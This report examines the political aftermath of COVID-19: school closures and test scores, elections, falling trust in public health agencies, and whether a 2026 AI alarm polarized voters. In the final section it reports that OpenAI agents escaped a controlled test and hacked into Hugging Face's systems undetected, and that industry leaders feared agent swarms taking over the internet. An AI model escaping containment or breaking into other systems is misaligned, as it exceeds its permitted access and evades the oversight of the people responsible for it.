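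Closures did not cause the whole decline in test scores. Scores began to fall around 2013, and reading scores fell at about the same annual rate before the pandemic as during it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Most students lag half a grade behind in reading scores*, which describes the 2026 Education Scorecard from Harvard and Stanford. In a summary by the Harvard Graduate School of Education, Kane called the pandemic "the mudslide that followed seven years of erosion". The earlier decline does less to weaken the comparison between schools that taught remotely for longer and shorter periods, because it affected both.

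The latest results show recovery among younger children but not among teenagers. The table combines figures from Education Week's *At Long Last, Reading Scores for Younger Students May Be Rising* (2026), IBTimes UK's *Federal Test Data Shows US Students Are Still Behind Pre-Pandemic Levels* (2026) and Los Angeles Times' *Teens' reading and math scores stagnate, younger students improve* (2026). NWEA is a testing company, and PISA is an international test of 15-year-olds.

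| Test | Students | Latest result |
|---|---|---|
| NAEP long-term trend, 2024–25 | Age 9 | Up 4 points in reading and math since 2022; reading back to its pre-pandemic level, math partly |
| NAEP long-term trend, 2024–25 | Age 13 | No measurable change since 2023; both subjects below 2020, reading about level with 1971 |
| NWEA, spring 2026 | Kindergarten to grade 8 | Reading up slightly, regaining 15–33% of the loss depending on grade; math up to grade 5, flat in middle school |
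| PISA, released September 2026 | Age 15 | Reading down 14 points, or six to seven months of learning, in line with other industrialized countries |

The recovery in scores at age 9 mostly reflects a new group of children, not a catch-up by those whose schools closed. NPR's *After years of declines, young students show gains in reading and math* (2026) explains that the nine-year-olds tested in 2024–25 were four when the pandemic began, and most started school after classrooms had reopened. The 13-year-olds were in second or third grade when schools closed, and they are still behind. This pattern fits the view that closures did lasting harm. But first and second graders tested by NWEA, who never had months of remote teaching, also read less well than children of that age did before the pandemic. Megan Kuhfeld of NWEA said she did not know whether the cause was schools or things like social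 media and less reading at home.

Chronic absence has also risen, from 15% of students before the pandemic to 23% in 2024–25, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Education. Closures may have weakened the habit of daily attendance, though absence rose in places that reopened early too.

### The defenders' case

In the summer of 2020 nobody knew how much schools would spread the virus, and later studies gave mixed answers. Chernozhukov, Kasahara and Schrimpf (2021), in *The Association of Opening K-12 Schools with the Spread of COVID-19*, found that fully opening in person was associated with a 5-percentage-point rise in the growth rate of a county's cases, and that the link was stronger where staff did not have to wear masks. *The Impact of School Opening Model on SARS-CoV-2 Community Incidence and Mortality* found increases in the South and, for full-time opening, in the Midwest,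 but none in regions that took more precautions. Research on Michigan and Washington, described in The Conversation, found no added spread when cases were fairly low, and possible spread above 21 cases per 100,000 people. Districts could therefore cite evidence for waiting to reopen when infections were high, but little for staying closed when they were low.

COVID-19 was rarely dangerous for children, but it could be for school staff. In July 2020, KFF estimated that about a quarter of teachers were at higher risk because of their age or health. District leaders also worried that resignations would leave them with too few teachers to open classrooms. These reasons for keeping schools closed became much weaker in March 2021, when the federal government told states to give teachers priority for vaccination. Some districts still taught most older students remotely until that summer.

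Many parents preferred remote school. Ujifusa reports that in Pew's summer survey, 43% of Black respondents wanted full-time online teaching, 32% wanted a mix and 8% wanted five days in person. White parents were more likely to favor reopening. A district serving mostly Black and Hispanic families could reasonably think it was doing what they wanted, although parents' fears may have come partly from what local officials told them. These families' children later suffered much of the learning loss.

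Scores also fell where schools reopened early or stayed open. Florida ordered its schools to offer in-person classes in August 2020, and its eighth-grade math score fell by 8 points between 2019 and 2022. California's fell by 6, though most of its students stayed remote into the spring of 2021. Sweden kept schools open for younger children throughout, and its PISA math score fell by about 20 points between 2018 and 2022, more than the American score did. These comparisons are only weak evidence that closures were harmless, because states and countries differ in many other ways, and studies that follow individual students find that closures clearly hurt learning.

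Whether the closures were worth that cost depends on how many deaths they prevented and how one weighs lives against children's future earnings. *US COVID-19 school closure was not cost-effective, but other measures were* (2024) concludes that they were not. Criticism of the closures has added to a wider argument about whether experts considered the downsides at all.

### Trust on education and the Virginia election

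Democrats had held a clear lead on education in polls for decades, but in November 2021 a Washington Post–ABC News poll found that 44% of Americans trusted Democrats more on the issue and 41% trusted Republicans more. In July 2022 a poll for Democrats for Education Reform, a group that supports charter schools, put Republicans ahead by 47% to 44% in closely contested congressional districts. The two polls surveyed different groups, so they don't establish a trend, and neither can separate the effect of school closures from that of the arguments then going on over masks in class and teaching about race.

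The best evidence on votes comes from Virginia's November 2021 election for governor. The Republican, Glenn Youngkin, campaigned against closures and won by about 2 points in a state Trump had lost by 10 a year earlier. Hartney compared Youngkin's gains over Trump across the state's 132 school districts. After adjusting for Trump's vote and the share of white voters, he found that Youngkin did 0.8 points better in districts where schools had been fully open for less than a month, according to Chalkbeat's *Did school closures help Youngkin win in Virginia?* (2021). In City Journal, a conservative think tank's magazine, Hartney and his co-author put the difference at half a point to one point.

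That is too small to have decided the election, but it may understate the effect. Voters in districts that reopened early could also have turned against Democrats over closures they read about, and a comparison between districts would miss this. Hartney acknowledged this, and that places with long closures may have had other restrictions voters disliked. One post-election poll gave Youngkin a 12-point lead over Terry McAuliffe on trust to handle schools, but McAuliffe had also said during the campaign that parents should not tell schools what to teach.

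A polling firm that worked for Democrats held an online focus group of 18 suburban Virginians who had voted for Biden. School closures bothered the group more than "critical race theory", the conservative label for much teaching about racism. One woman said her vote for Youngkin was "against the party that closed the schools for so long last year" (The New Republic). The group was too small to show how common this view was.

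The national mood explains much of the rest. Biden's approval had dropped sharply by that November, and Virginia usually elects a governor from the party that has just lost the White House. New Jersey voted the same day and swung toward Republicans by about as much, though its Democratic governor won reelection. Many New Jersey schools had also been slow to reopen, so the comparison doesn't rule out closures as a cause.

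### San Francisco, 2022 and 2024

On 15 February 2022 San Francisco, where about 85% of voters had chosen Biden, recalled three members of its school board, each by roughly 70% to 30% or more. Most of the city's middle and high school students had not returned to class until August 2021, and the city had sued its own school district to make it reopen. But the result can't be credited to closures alone. During the closure the board had also voted to rename 44 schools, a decision it later suspended, and had ended admission by grades and test scores at the selective Lowell High School, which angered many Chinese American families. One of the three members had also written tweets about Asian Americans that many people found racist.

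The recall did very little harm to the Democratic Party. The city's Democratic mayor, London Breed, supported it and appointed the replacements. The recall shows that anger over schools extended well beyond Republicans, and that voters on the left could punish officials without changing party.

Republicans expected more from the midterm elections that November. In April the Republican National Committee claimed that 19 of the 20 states that did most to get students back in class had Republican leaders (RNC's *A lesson for Democrats on schools* (2022)). Some results fit that message. Ron DeSantis, who had made early reopening part of his record in Florida, won a second term by 19 points after winning his first by less than half a point. The only sitting governor to lose was Steve Sisolak, a Democrat in Nevada, where the largest school district had been remote for about a year. But in Michigan,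 Gretchen Whitmer won by almost 11 points against an opponent who attacked her over closures, and the Democratic governors of California and Illinois won easily. Republicans took the House narrowly and failed to take the Senate. The Supreme Court had ended the constitutional right to abortion that June, which probably helped Democrats more than closures hurt them.

When Trump won the presidency in November 2024, most schools had been open for three years. He gained among Hispanic voters and residents of large cities, whose schools had stayed closed longest. The Week's *Conservatives aren't the only ones mad about school closures* had already described Hispanic parents drifting away from Democrats. But voters named the economy far more often than schools as the reason for their vote. Even if Trump gained more in districts that had stayed remote, that would not show that closures were the cause,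 because those districts were mostly urban and city residents were also unhappy about prices, rents and immigration. In Virginia, where the case for an effect had been strongest, the Democrat Abigail Spanberger won the governorship in November 2025 by about 15 points.

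## How much trust did public health agencies lose, and why?

Public health agencies lost trust twice. Republicans' confidence in scientists and the CDC dropped in 2020 and 2021 and has recovered only slightly. Most Democrats kept trusting the CDC until Trump's second administration took it over in 2025, and then their trust dropped faster than Republicans' had. Experts' mistakes probably explain part of the first drop. But Americans also lost confidence in the police, the military and business leaders in those years, so the pandemic response can't explain all of it.

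### Confidence in scientists

Pew regularly asks how much confidence people have in scientists to act in the public's best interests. The table gives the share of each party who answered "a great deal" or "a fair amount". The figures come from Kennedy and Kikuchi's *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?* (2026).

| Survey | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|
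| April 2020 | 91% | 85% | +6 |
| November 2020 | 91% | 77% | +14 |
| December 2021 | 90% | 63% | +27 |
| October 2023 | 86% | 61% | +25 |
| October 2025 | 90% | 65% | +25 |

Republicans account for nearly all the growth in the gap. Their confidence in scientists fell 8 points between April and November 2020, while Trump was president. It fell another 14 by December 2021, during the vaccine campaign, the first mandates and Biden's first year in office. Confidence among White Republicans fell from 85% in April 2020 to 64% in October 2025. Black Americans have about as much confidence in scientists as they did five years ago.

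Confidence among Democrats changed more than the table shows. The share with "a great deal" of confidence rose from 52% to 55% during 2020, fell to 37% by October 2023 and rose again to 44% in 2025. Among Republicans, that share fell from 27% to 13% by December 2021 and has stayed close to that level.

### Trust in the CDC

In March 2020, roughly 85% of people in each party trusted the CDC, according to the Washington Examiner's *RFK Jr. vaccine changes have hurt trust, with even some Republicans wary*. KFF's president, Drew Altman, puts the Republican figure at 90% (Healthcare Purchasing News' *Poll Finds Public Trust in CDC At Its Lowest Point* (2026)). KFF polls showed trust in health agencies falling in 2022, mostly among Republicans. In September 2023, 88% of Democrats trusted the CDC for information about vaccines, compared with about 40% of Republicans. The 2020 and 2023 figures are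 not strictly comparable, because the 2020 question can't have been about COVID-19 vaccines, which did not exist yet.

The second fall began after Robert F. Kennedy Jr. became health secretary in February 2025. The table combines three pollsters' figures.

| Question | Date | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts the CDC for vaccine information (KFF) | April 2025 | 70% | 51% | +19 |
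| | January 2026 | 55% | 43% | +12 |
| CDC is doing an excellent or good job (Gallup) | September 2024 | 65% | 19% | +46 |
| | September 2025 | 34% | 29% | +5 |
| Trusts CDC health recommendations (Harvard) | Spring 2025 | 92% | 63% | +29 |
| | Spring 2026 | 34% | 67% | −33 |

The Gallup figures come from Axios' *CDC's public image craters yet again under RFK Jr* (2025). The Harvard figures come from a poll of 2,205 adults by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health (2026) and the de Beaumont Foundation. The pollsters asked different questions, which probably explains much of the difference in their results for Republicans. Many Republicans who accept the CDC's advice on other subjects still distrust what it tells them about vaccines. KFF (2026) also reports independents separately, while Gallup and Harvard count independents who lean toward a party as members of it.

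All three found a steep fall among Democrats. The gap between the parties in Gallup's polling almost closed, but only because Democrats came to rate the CDC nearly as badly as Republicans did.

In October 2025, 90% of Democrats still had confidence in scientists, so they were probably judging the CDC's new leaders rather than science itself. Those leaders had replaced the agency's vaccine advisers and would soon shorten the childhood vaccine schedule. Kennedy predicted that the shorter schedule would "rebuild trust in public health". Among people who had heard about the change, 53% told KFF that it made them trust federal health agencies less, and 14% said more.

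State and local health departments also lost trust. In the Harvard poll, trust in state departments fell from 80% to 66% in a year, and trust in local ones fell from 82% to 70%.

### Doctors and hospitals

In *Trust in Physicians and Hospitals During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2024), Perlis, Ognyanova and colleagues analyzed 24 rounds of an online survey with 443,455 respondents in all. The share who trusted doctors and hospitals "a lot" fell from 71.5% in April 2020 to 40.1% in January 2024. It fell substantially in every age, sex, race, education, income and regional group they examined.

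The fall in trust looks larger than it was, partly because trust in medicine rose when the pandemic began. In Gallup's polls, confidence in the medical system jumped from 36% in 2019 to 51% in 2020 and was back at 34% by 2023. The survey's question also changed, from trust to handle the outbreak until August 2022 to trust to do what is right after that. When the researchers put both versions to the same 4,001 people, the answers were similar but not identical.

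Trust in doctors differed less by party than trust in the CDC. In spring and summer 2023, about 51% of Democrats, 39% of Republicans and 36% of independents surveyed trusted doctors and hospitals a lot. The researchers also asked people with little or no trust to explain why, and used a language model to sort 200 of the answers. In 35% of them, the main complaint was that money came before patients, and in 27.5% it was poor or negligent care. Only 13.5% were about outside influences and agendas, the category closest to the political arguments over COVID-19. Doctors may therefore have lost trust for reasons that predate the pandemic, such as the cost of care.

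### Institutions with no part in the pandemic

The loss of trust in health officials could partly reflect a general loss of confidence in institutions rather than a judgment of those officials in particular. Between 2020 and 2023, confidence fell in all eight groups that Pew asked about, including the military, police officers, religious leaders and journalists. Gallup's measure of average confidence in major American institutions, which include banks and the Supreme Court, fell from 36% to 26% over the same years.

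In Gallup's polls, the share of respondents who rated the CDC's work excellent or good dropped from 64% in 2019 to 40% in 2021. Ratings of many other federal agencies also dropped sharply in those two years, and none of those agencies had regained its earlier rating by 2024 (Postal Times' *Government Agency Ratings Remain Largely Negative*).

The CDC's second fall also had parallels at other agencies. Between 2024 and 2025, the Environmental Protection Agency's rating fell by 26 points among Democrats and rose by 10 among Republicans, much as the CDC's did (Government Executive, 2025). Gallup's *Americans' Job Ratings of Six Key U.S. Agencies Worsen* reports similar swings after the presidency changed hands in 2017 and 2021. Most of the CDC's decline among Democrats by September 2025 was therefore probably a reaction to Trump's return, though KFF found a further decline after that.

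A change of president explains the first fall less well. Republicans' confidence in scientists was 66% in October 2024 and 65% a year later, though it should have recovered when Trump returned if they had simply been reacting to Biden.

### The experts' mistakes

In February 2022 Gillian SteelFisher's group at Harvard surveyed 4,208 adults about their trust in public health agencies. Those with little trust mainly said that the agencies' recommendations were inconsistent and politically influenced. Some may have found these reasons after they had already lost trust, but several episodes gave them grounds for complaint.

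The first was the reversal on masks. Anthony Fauci said in June 2020 that experts had worried about leaving hospitals short, but officials had also told the public that masks would not protect them. In The Rheumatologist's *Honesty & Trust*, a doctor sympathetic to Fauci complains that this message did not match his reason. In the officials' defense, evidence that people without symptoms could spread the virus was also growing that March. A Pew survey in April, more than two weeks after the reversal, found Republican confidence in scientists slightly higher than in 2019, so the episode did little harm at first. It may have done more later, because critics could cite it whenever advice changed. That December, Fauci gave critics another example when he told the New York Times that he had raised his public estimates of the immunity needed to stop the virus partly because more people had become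 willing to get vaccinated.

In June 2020 more than 1,000 health professionals and others signed an open letter supporting the protests over the police killing of George Floyd. The letter called the protests vital to public health and recommended masks and distancing. It opposed protests against stay-at-home orders and described those protests as rooted in white nationalism. The signatories judged the two kinds of outdoor protest by their politics, which looked like a double standard to people who had been told not to hold funerals. The signatories argued that racism also kills people. They did not speak for the government, and the CDC's director, Robert Redfield, told Congress that the protests could spread the virus. The economist Dhaval Dave and colleagues later compared about 300 cities and found no clear rise in cases after protests, partly because other residents stayed home more.

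In October 2020, three professors at Harvard, Oxford and Stanford published the Great Barrington Declaration, which proposed letting people at low risk live normally and build up immunity while society protected the vulnerable. Four days later Francis Collins, the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), wrote to Fauci that it came from "three fringe epidemiologists" and called for a "quick and devastating published take down". Many scientists had sound objections, above all that nobody had explained how to protect the vulnerable while the virus spread through everyone else. But Collins's message showed a senior official planning to discredit critics. The message became public only in the second half of December 2021, after Pew had finished that month's survey, so it can't have caused the fall in trust recorded by then. Jay Bhattacharya, one of the three professors, became director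 of the NIH in 2025.

Scientists also dismissed a laboratory origin too early, whether or not it turns out to be right. In February 2020, 27 of them condemned "conspiracy theories" about an unnatural origin in a letter to *The Lancet*. Its organizer, Peter Daszak, ran a group that had funded research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. In March an influential paper in *Nature Medicine* called every laboratory scenario implausible, though messages released by a House committee in 2023 showed that some of its authors had privately taken the idea seriously. Facebook removed posts claiming the virus was man-made until May 2021, when Biden ordered an intelligence review. The question is still open. The FBI, the Department of Energy and the CIA lean toward a laboratory accident, the last two with low confidence, while many virologists think the virus came from animals.

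Officials also overstated how well vaccines stopped transmission. In March 2021 the CDC's director, Rochelle Walensky, said on television that vaccinated people "do not carry the virus", and her agency qualified the remark within days. In July Biden told a town hall that vaccinated people would not get COVID-19. That month an outbreak in Provincetown, Massachusetts, infected 469 state residents, about three-quarters of them fully vaccinated, and the CDC told vaccinated people in high-risk areas to wear masks indoors again. The vaccines did prevent most infections before the Delta variant arrived, so the early claims had some basis. But people who had accepted a shot or a mandate because of those claims had reason to feel misled. The timing of this episode fits the larger fall in Republican trust better than the timing of the mask reversal does, though the mandates and a Democratic president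 also came in 2021.

### Attacks by politicians and false information

In 2020, Trump's appointees pressed the CDC to change its scientific reports, and in October Trump called Fauci a "disaster". These attacks probably explain some of the 8 points that Republicans lost by that November. Yet earlier attacks seem to have done little damage. The Daily Climate's *Public trust in science faces political challenges* summarizes research finding that attacks on science during Trump's first term did not significantly erode public trust, and that confidence rose in some groups. Republican confidence in scientists was already high when the pandemic began. Attacks may do more damage when a recent mistake makes them believable.

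False information is harder to separate from distrust, because people who distrust officials are also more willing to believe those officials' opponents. In November 2021, a KFF poll found that nearly eight in ten adults believed, or were unsure about, at least one of eight false statements about COVID-19. Respectable sources also spread errors. In Boston Review, the philosophers Cailin O'Connor and James Owen Weatherall describe preliminary findings that kept spreading after later research refuted them, and news outlets that did not always correct their reports.

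### Macedo and Lee's argument

The fullest case that institutions brought distrust on themselves comes from Macedo and Lee (2025), in *In Covid’s Wake*. Stephen Macedo and Frances Lee are political scientists at Princeton. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Pandemic plans written before 2020 rated the evidence for closures and distancing rules as very weak and warned of high costs, and governments set the plans aside.
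2. The burden fell most heavily on people who could not work from home, while the experts and officials who favored the rules mostly could.
3. Journalists, scientists and universities should have tested the policy. Instead they treated disagreement as a moral failing and shut out critics.
4. The benefit remains unproven. Before vaccines, states with stricter rules did not have lower death rates than states with looser ones.

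In their reply to critics in Boston Review, Macedo and Lee say the data cannot rule out that the restrictions had "no effect" on deaths, though they do not claim that the restrictions achieved nothing. They compared states after adjusting for age, obesity, urbanization and health insurance. They also cite a study by Eran Bendavid and Chirag Patel, which ran nearly 100,000 statistical models on data from 181 countries and found no clear pattern linking government policy to outcomes. But they accept that vaccines saved lives. Their opening essay, excerpted on Bunk, reports that by January 2023 mortality was nearly 30% higher in Republican-leaning states, which had lower vaccination rates, and that the difference appeared only after vaccines became available.

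Macedo accepts that some early mistakes were understandable in "the fog of war" (Public Discourse). He and Lee mainly object to officials' use of the slogan "follow the science". Scientists can estimate what closing a school will do, but whether to close it depends on how people weigh the harms. Presenting that choice as a scientific result left parents and business owners without a say. They think institutions will regain trust only by being more honest about uncertainty.

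### Replies to Macedo and Lee

Adam Gaffney, an intensive-care doctor near Boston, objects in Boston Review that Macedo and Lee ask in their book how policy could have disrupted lives less, but not how it could have prevented more deaths. He argues that reduced human contact must have slowed COVID-19, because flu and other respiratory viruses almost vanished in the first year. One antibody study suggested that four in five Americans had not been infected by May 2021, and infections delayed until after vaccination were less likely to kill. Macedo and Lee reply that slower spread does not prove fewer deaths, and that the new virus may have crowded out flu.

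A letter to Princeton Alumni Weekly calls their statistics too simple and claims that 300,000 American deaths could have been prevented before vaccines were widely available. Comparing states is indeed a weak test of whether staying home helped. In phone data from 2020, people in Republican and Democratic counties behaved much alike, so strict and lax states probably differed less in behavior than in law. Even if staying home had a real benefit, it would barely show up in the comparison.

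O'Connor and Weatherall concede that officials mixed scientific evidence with moral judgment and that school closures did severe harm. But they think the decisions of March 2020 were reasonable given what was known then. Hospitals in Italy and New York were overwhelmed, and more than 1% of infected people on the cruise ship Diamond Princess had died. About 80% of Americans approved of stay-at-home orders that April. Only one incumbent governor lost in the next elections.

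The law professor Wendy Parmet points out in *Reflections and Revisionism* (2026) that the book defines the "laptop class" broadly but blames mainly public health experts, academics and progressives. A review on a law blog, *Macedo and Lee's "In Covid's Wake" (long post)* (2025), finds the book both thought-provoking and frustrating. It describes the book as two books in one, the first about how experts treated critics and the second about whether state policies worked. A reader can accept the first argument without the second. Even if closures saved many lives, Collins should not have tried to crush a dissenting proposal.

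The book's evidence also doesn't show that these failures caused the loss of trust. Democratic states kept restrictions longest, yet about 90% of Democrats still had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists at the end of 2021. If living under the policies had been the main cause, the people under the strictest ones should have lost the most trust. The share of Democrats with strong confidence had dropped by 2023, which suggests that some of them were disappointed. But most of the party gap probably arose because Republicans heard about experts' mistakes from sources they trusted, such as conservative media and politicians, who attributed the mistakes to bad faith.

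### Legal powers, staff and budgets

State legislatures began limiting health officials' powers in 2021. By early 2023, at least 30 states, nearly all with Republican legislatures, had passed such laws, according to a Washington Post analysis. Ohio's Republican legislature passed its law over the veto of the state's Republican governor, Mike DeWine. The law lets legislators cancel health orders and ends a governor's emergency after 90 days unless they extend it. It also bars local health boards from quarantining people who have neither a diagnosis nor known contact with a case. In Pennsylvania, voters amended the state constitution in May 2021 so that a governor's emergency ends after 21 days, rather than 90, unless the legislature extends it.

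Courts also cut back officials' powers. Wisconsin's supreme court struck down the state's stay-at-home order in May 2020, and Michigan's supreme court ruled in October 2020 that Governor Gretchen Whitmer had lacked authority for many of her emergency orders. In August 2021 the US Supreme Court ended the CDC's ban on evictions. In April 2022 a federal judge in Florida threw out the CDC's mask rule for planes and trains.

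Supporters of the new limits argue that months of closures involve choices about values, which elected legislators should make. Macedo and Lee agree with one of their critics that leaders repeatedly bypassed legislative debate. Opponents mainly argue that legislatures are too slow, since an outbreak can double in days and many legislatures meet for only part of the year. The limits also apply to diseases unrelated to the COVID-19 dispute, so a health officer facing measles may have less power to quarantine people than in 2019.

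Public health agencies lost many experienced officials. Between April and December 2020, at least 181 state and local public health leaders in 38 states resigned, retired or were fired, according to a count by the Associated Press and Kaiser Health News. Some had received threats. In March 2025 Kennedy announced plans to shrink his department from about 82,000 employees to 62,000, which included cutting about 2,400 jobs at the CDC. In August a man who blamed the COVID-19 vaccine for his poor health shot at the CDC's Atlanta headquarters and killed a police officer. Later that month the administration fired the agency's director, Susan Monarez, less than a month after she took office, and several senior officials resigned.

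Federal money for public health rose during the emergency and then fell. In March 2025 the health department canceled about $11 billion in pandemic-era grants to states and localities, though a court blocked the cuts in states that sued. For 2026 the administration asked Congress to cut the CDC's budget by about half, but Congress rejected most of that cut.

Kennedy and other officials justified the overhaul partly by citing the agencies' loss of trust, but Republican voters' distrust did not mean they wanted less science. In Pew's October 2025 survey, 76% of Republicans and 93% of Democrats called government investment in research worthwhile. The overall share had risen 6 points since 2023, mainly because support grew among Republicans.

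## Did the AI alarm of 2026 split voters as COVID-19 did?

By the midterm elections of November 2026, the AI alarm had not split voters as COVID-19 did. Democrats were more worried about AI than Republicans and more supportive of regulation, and the gap between the parties on most poll questions that autumn was about 13 to 30 points. Part of that gap had opened before the alarm, mainly because Democrats had grown more worried. A month after Trump called the danger a hoax, most Republicans still thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI. The alarm may have widened the gap further, but it is hard to say by how much because most of the party figures come from questions that pollsters asked only once.

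### The parties before the alarm

In the summer of 2025 the parties seemed to agree about AI. When the Senate removed a proposed ban on state AI laws, only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it. Senators had several reasons for their votes, including states' rights and children's safety online, so the near-unanimous vote is weak evidence that they agreed about catastrophic risk. Pew also found that year that the two parties were equally concerned about AI in daily life.

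A year later Democrats were ahead of Republicans by 7 points on the same question. The alarm can't have caused that gap, because it began in July and Pew Research Center did the interviews for *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) on 22–28 June. Opinion on jobs had changed in a similar way. Pew reported that in 2024, 70% of Republicans and 58% of Democrats expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years. By June 2026, 68% of Republicans and 75% of Democrats expected this, so nearly all the change was among Democrats.

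The parties differed much less on AI rules. The table gives some results from the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10–11 June. The institute favors regulating AI.

| Proposal | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems | 88% | 83% | +5 |
| No AI smarter than humans until companies can show they control it | 84% | 83% | +1 |
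| Mandatory safety standards rather than no regulation | 82% | 77% | +5 |
| Mandatory safety testing before release | 72% | 72% | 0 |
| National-security testing of the most capable models | 56% | 65% | −9 |
| Limits on exporting AI software and hardware to adversaries | 61% | 72% | −11 |

Republicans were more supportive than Democrats of rules concerning national security or foreign rivals. Twenty percent of Republicans and 16% of Democrats wanted to bar states from regulating AI, which fits the Senate's vote.

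Support was probably less firm than these figures suggest. The institute asked people whether they agreed or disagreed with the off switch and the other control measures, and people tend to agree with a statement that sounds reasonable when agreeing has no consequences for them. It recruited respondents from online panels that anyone can join. With about 340 Republicans in the sample, chance could shift a party gap by 6 or 7 points, so most of the gaps in the table could be zero.

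Opinions of AI companies had already begun to divide by party. In the Axios Harris poll of company reputations, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026 (Washington Times, 2026). Nvidia, Meta and X also had better reputations among Republicans.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and joined the ranking in 2026, had a gap of only 1 point. Earlier that year Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, after the company refused to let them be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. People may therefore have been judging AI companies partly by how well they got on with Trump. John Gerzema, who runs the polling firm, instead said the companies had shifted to the right because of their innovation and market dominance.

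Which party's voters worried more about losing control of AI depended on the question. Fox News polled 1,004 registered voters between 28 February and 2 March 2026 and found that 58% of Republicans were extremely or very concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans, compared with 52% of all voters. Supporters of Trump's MAGA movement were among the most worried groups, at 61%, according to Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives*.

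YouGov found the opposite order at almost the same time. In its *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. The figures apparently come from its survey of 2,177 adults, published as *Technology and Its Effects* (2026). Some of those concerned may have been thinking of nuclear weapons, and a person can expect machines to take control without expecting extinction.

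Few voters cared much about AI as a political issue. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June, reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026), 27% thought AI would probably cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. Another study from before the summer, by Clearer Thinking, which builds tools for better reasoning, found that political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern about AI, though conservatives were slightly less worried about inequality and discrimination.

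### The alarm by date

- **July:** AI agents made by OpenAI escaped a controlled test and hacked into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Neither company knew at first, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.
- **8 September:** Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic. He posted that Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had also worked, were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, then put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade at more than 10%, according to Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*.
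- **The next few days:** Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent who sits with the Democrats, proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would suspend AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules.
- **12 September:** Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for slower development. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. Sam Altman of OpenAI backed him.
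- **14 September:** Trump called the danger a hoax.
- **15 September:** Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, headlined a forum in Washington called the Pro-Human Assembly.
- **29 September:** Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord has no legal force, according to the Associated Press.
- **3 November:** Democrats won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections.

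Prospect, a British magazine, pointed out that philosophers and computer scientists had been making these warnings for years, and suggested that Coxon's posts may have been the last straw for people already uneasy about AI. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 69% said they had followed the story of AI companies calling for a slowdown, so most Americans had some chance to hear what politicians said about it.

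### Trump's statements

In posts on 14 September, Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world and "destroying Humanity" a hoax. He said there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers that pleased only China, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and asked why the leaders of an industry would call for regulation that could bankrupt them.

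Basu (2026) noted in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Trump accused Democrats of stoking panic about AI and grouped fears of it with the Russia investigation, climate change and his impeachments. That afternoon he told a technology conference by speakerphone that "the robots will not be taking over". His AI adviser David Sacks and Sacks's podcast co-hosts had already suggested that the alarm was a coordinated operation timed for the election.

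When Trump spoke of a "new hoax" in February 2020, he was complaining about Democrats' criticism of his response to the virus. In 2026 he called the danger of AI itself a hoax, which gave voters a clearer cue than anything he said about the virus in spring 2020.

Trump's actions sent a less consistent signal. He revoked President Biden's order on AI oversight when he returned to office in 2025, then issued a fuller order of his own in June 2026. That month his administration barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to two of its models. In the September posts he cited his dealings with the company as proof that he could control it. Two weeks later he stood with the companies as they signed the accord, and said they had agreed to a "constitution" to police themselves. Supporters could conclude either that AI was safe or that it needed watching and Trump was doing so.

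### COVID-19 in the argument over AI

Some conservative writers compared the alarm to the pandemic almost at once. Gary Bauer, a Christian conservative who once ran for president, asked on 15 September whether the panic over AI was "this election year's COVID". His *AI Panic & COVID* (2026), in The Patriot Post, argues that Democratic governors used the virus as an excuse to close the economy and change election rules, and that this helped defeat Trump in 2020. He thinks Democrats wanted to repeat this before the midterms by spreading fear of AI and data centers. Some of his history is wrong. Republican governors issued stay-at-home orders too, and nobody has shown that cheating decided the 2020 election. But he accepts that AI has real dangers, and he wants data centers to supply their own electricity and water.

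Sasha Stone, a commentator critical of the Democrats, thought the alarm was "beginning to feel a lot like COVID and the masks". In *The Democrats Push AI Panic Ahead of the Midterms*, she suggested that Democrats needed young voters and knew that these voters distrusted AI. Lind (2026) titled his essay for the website UnHerd *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*. After the election, on 22 November, Shurk (2026) made the same comparison in *AI Is COVID 2.0*, describing the pandemic as an excuse for mass surveillance and censorship and urging readers to keep the Bill of Rights this time.

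Other columnists also called the panic manufactured, but without relying on the pandemic. Hammer (2026), in *AI Moral Panic Demands Leadership, Not Pandering*, said that unpopular parties had made AI this year's bogeyman. In Townhall's *AI and the Same Old Politicized Hysteria* (2026), Victor Davis Hanson compared the alarm to 1960s fears of overpopulation and to climate warnings. He quoted Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, as saying that Democrats were trying to politicize the subject. Kennedy had himself proposed AI rules, as had Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican. RedState's *A Few Stray 'Terminators' Are Worth Blocking Leftists From an AI Information* (2026) objected to prison terms in Sanders's bill and suggested that large AI companies may want rules that would burden smaller rivals.

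Unlike people who worry about AI, Bauer and Shurk took the pandemic as a reason to reject safety measures, because they believed officials had exaggerated it to gain power. A reader who agrees with them about 2020 could dismiss the AI warnings without looking at the evidence. This is one way a split over one danger could carry over to another, although a handful of columns can't show how many voters thought like this.

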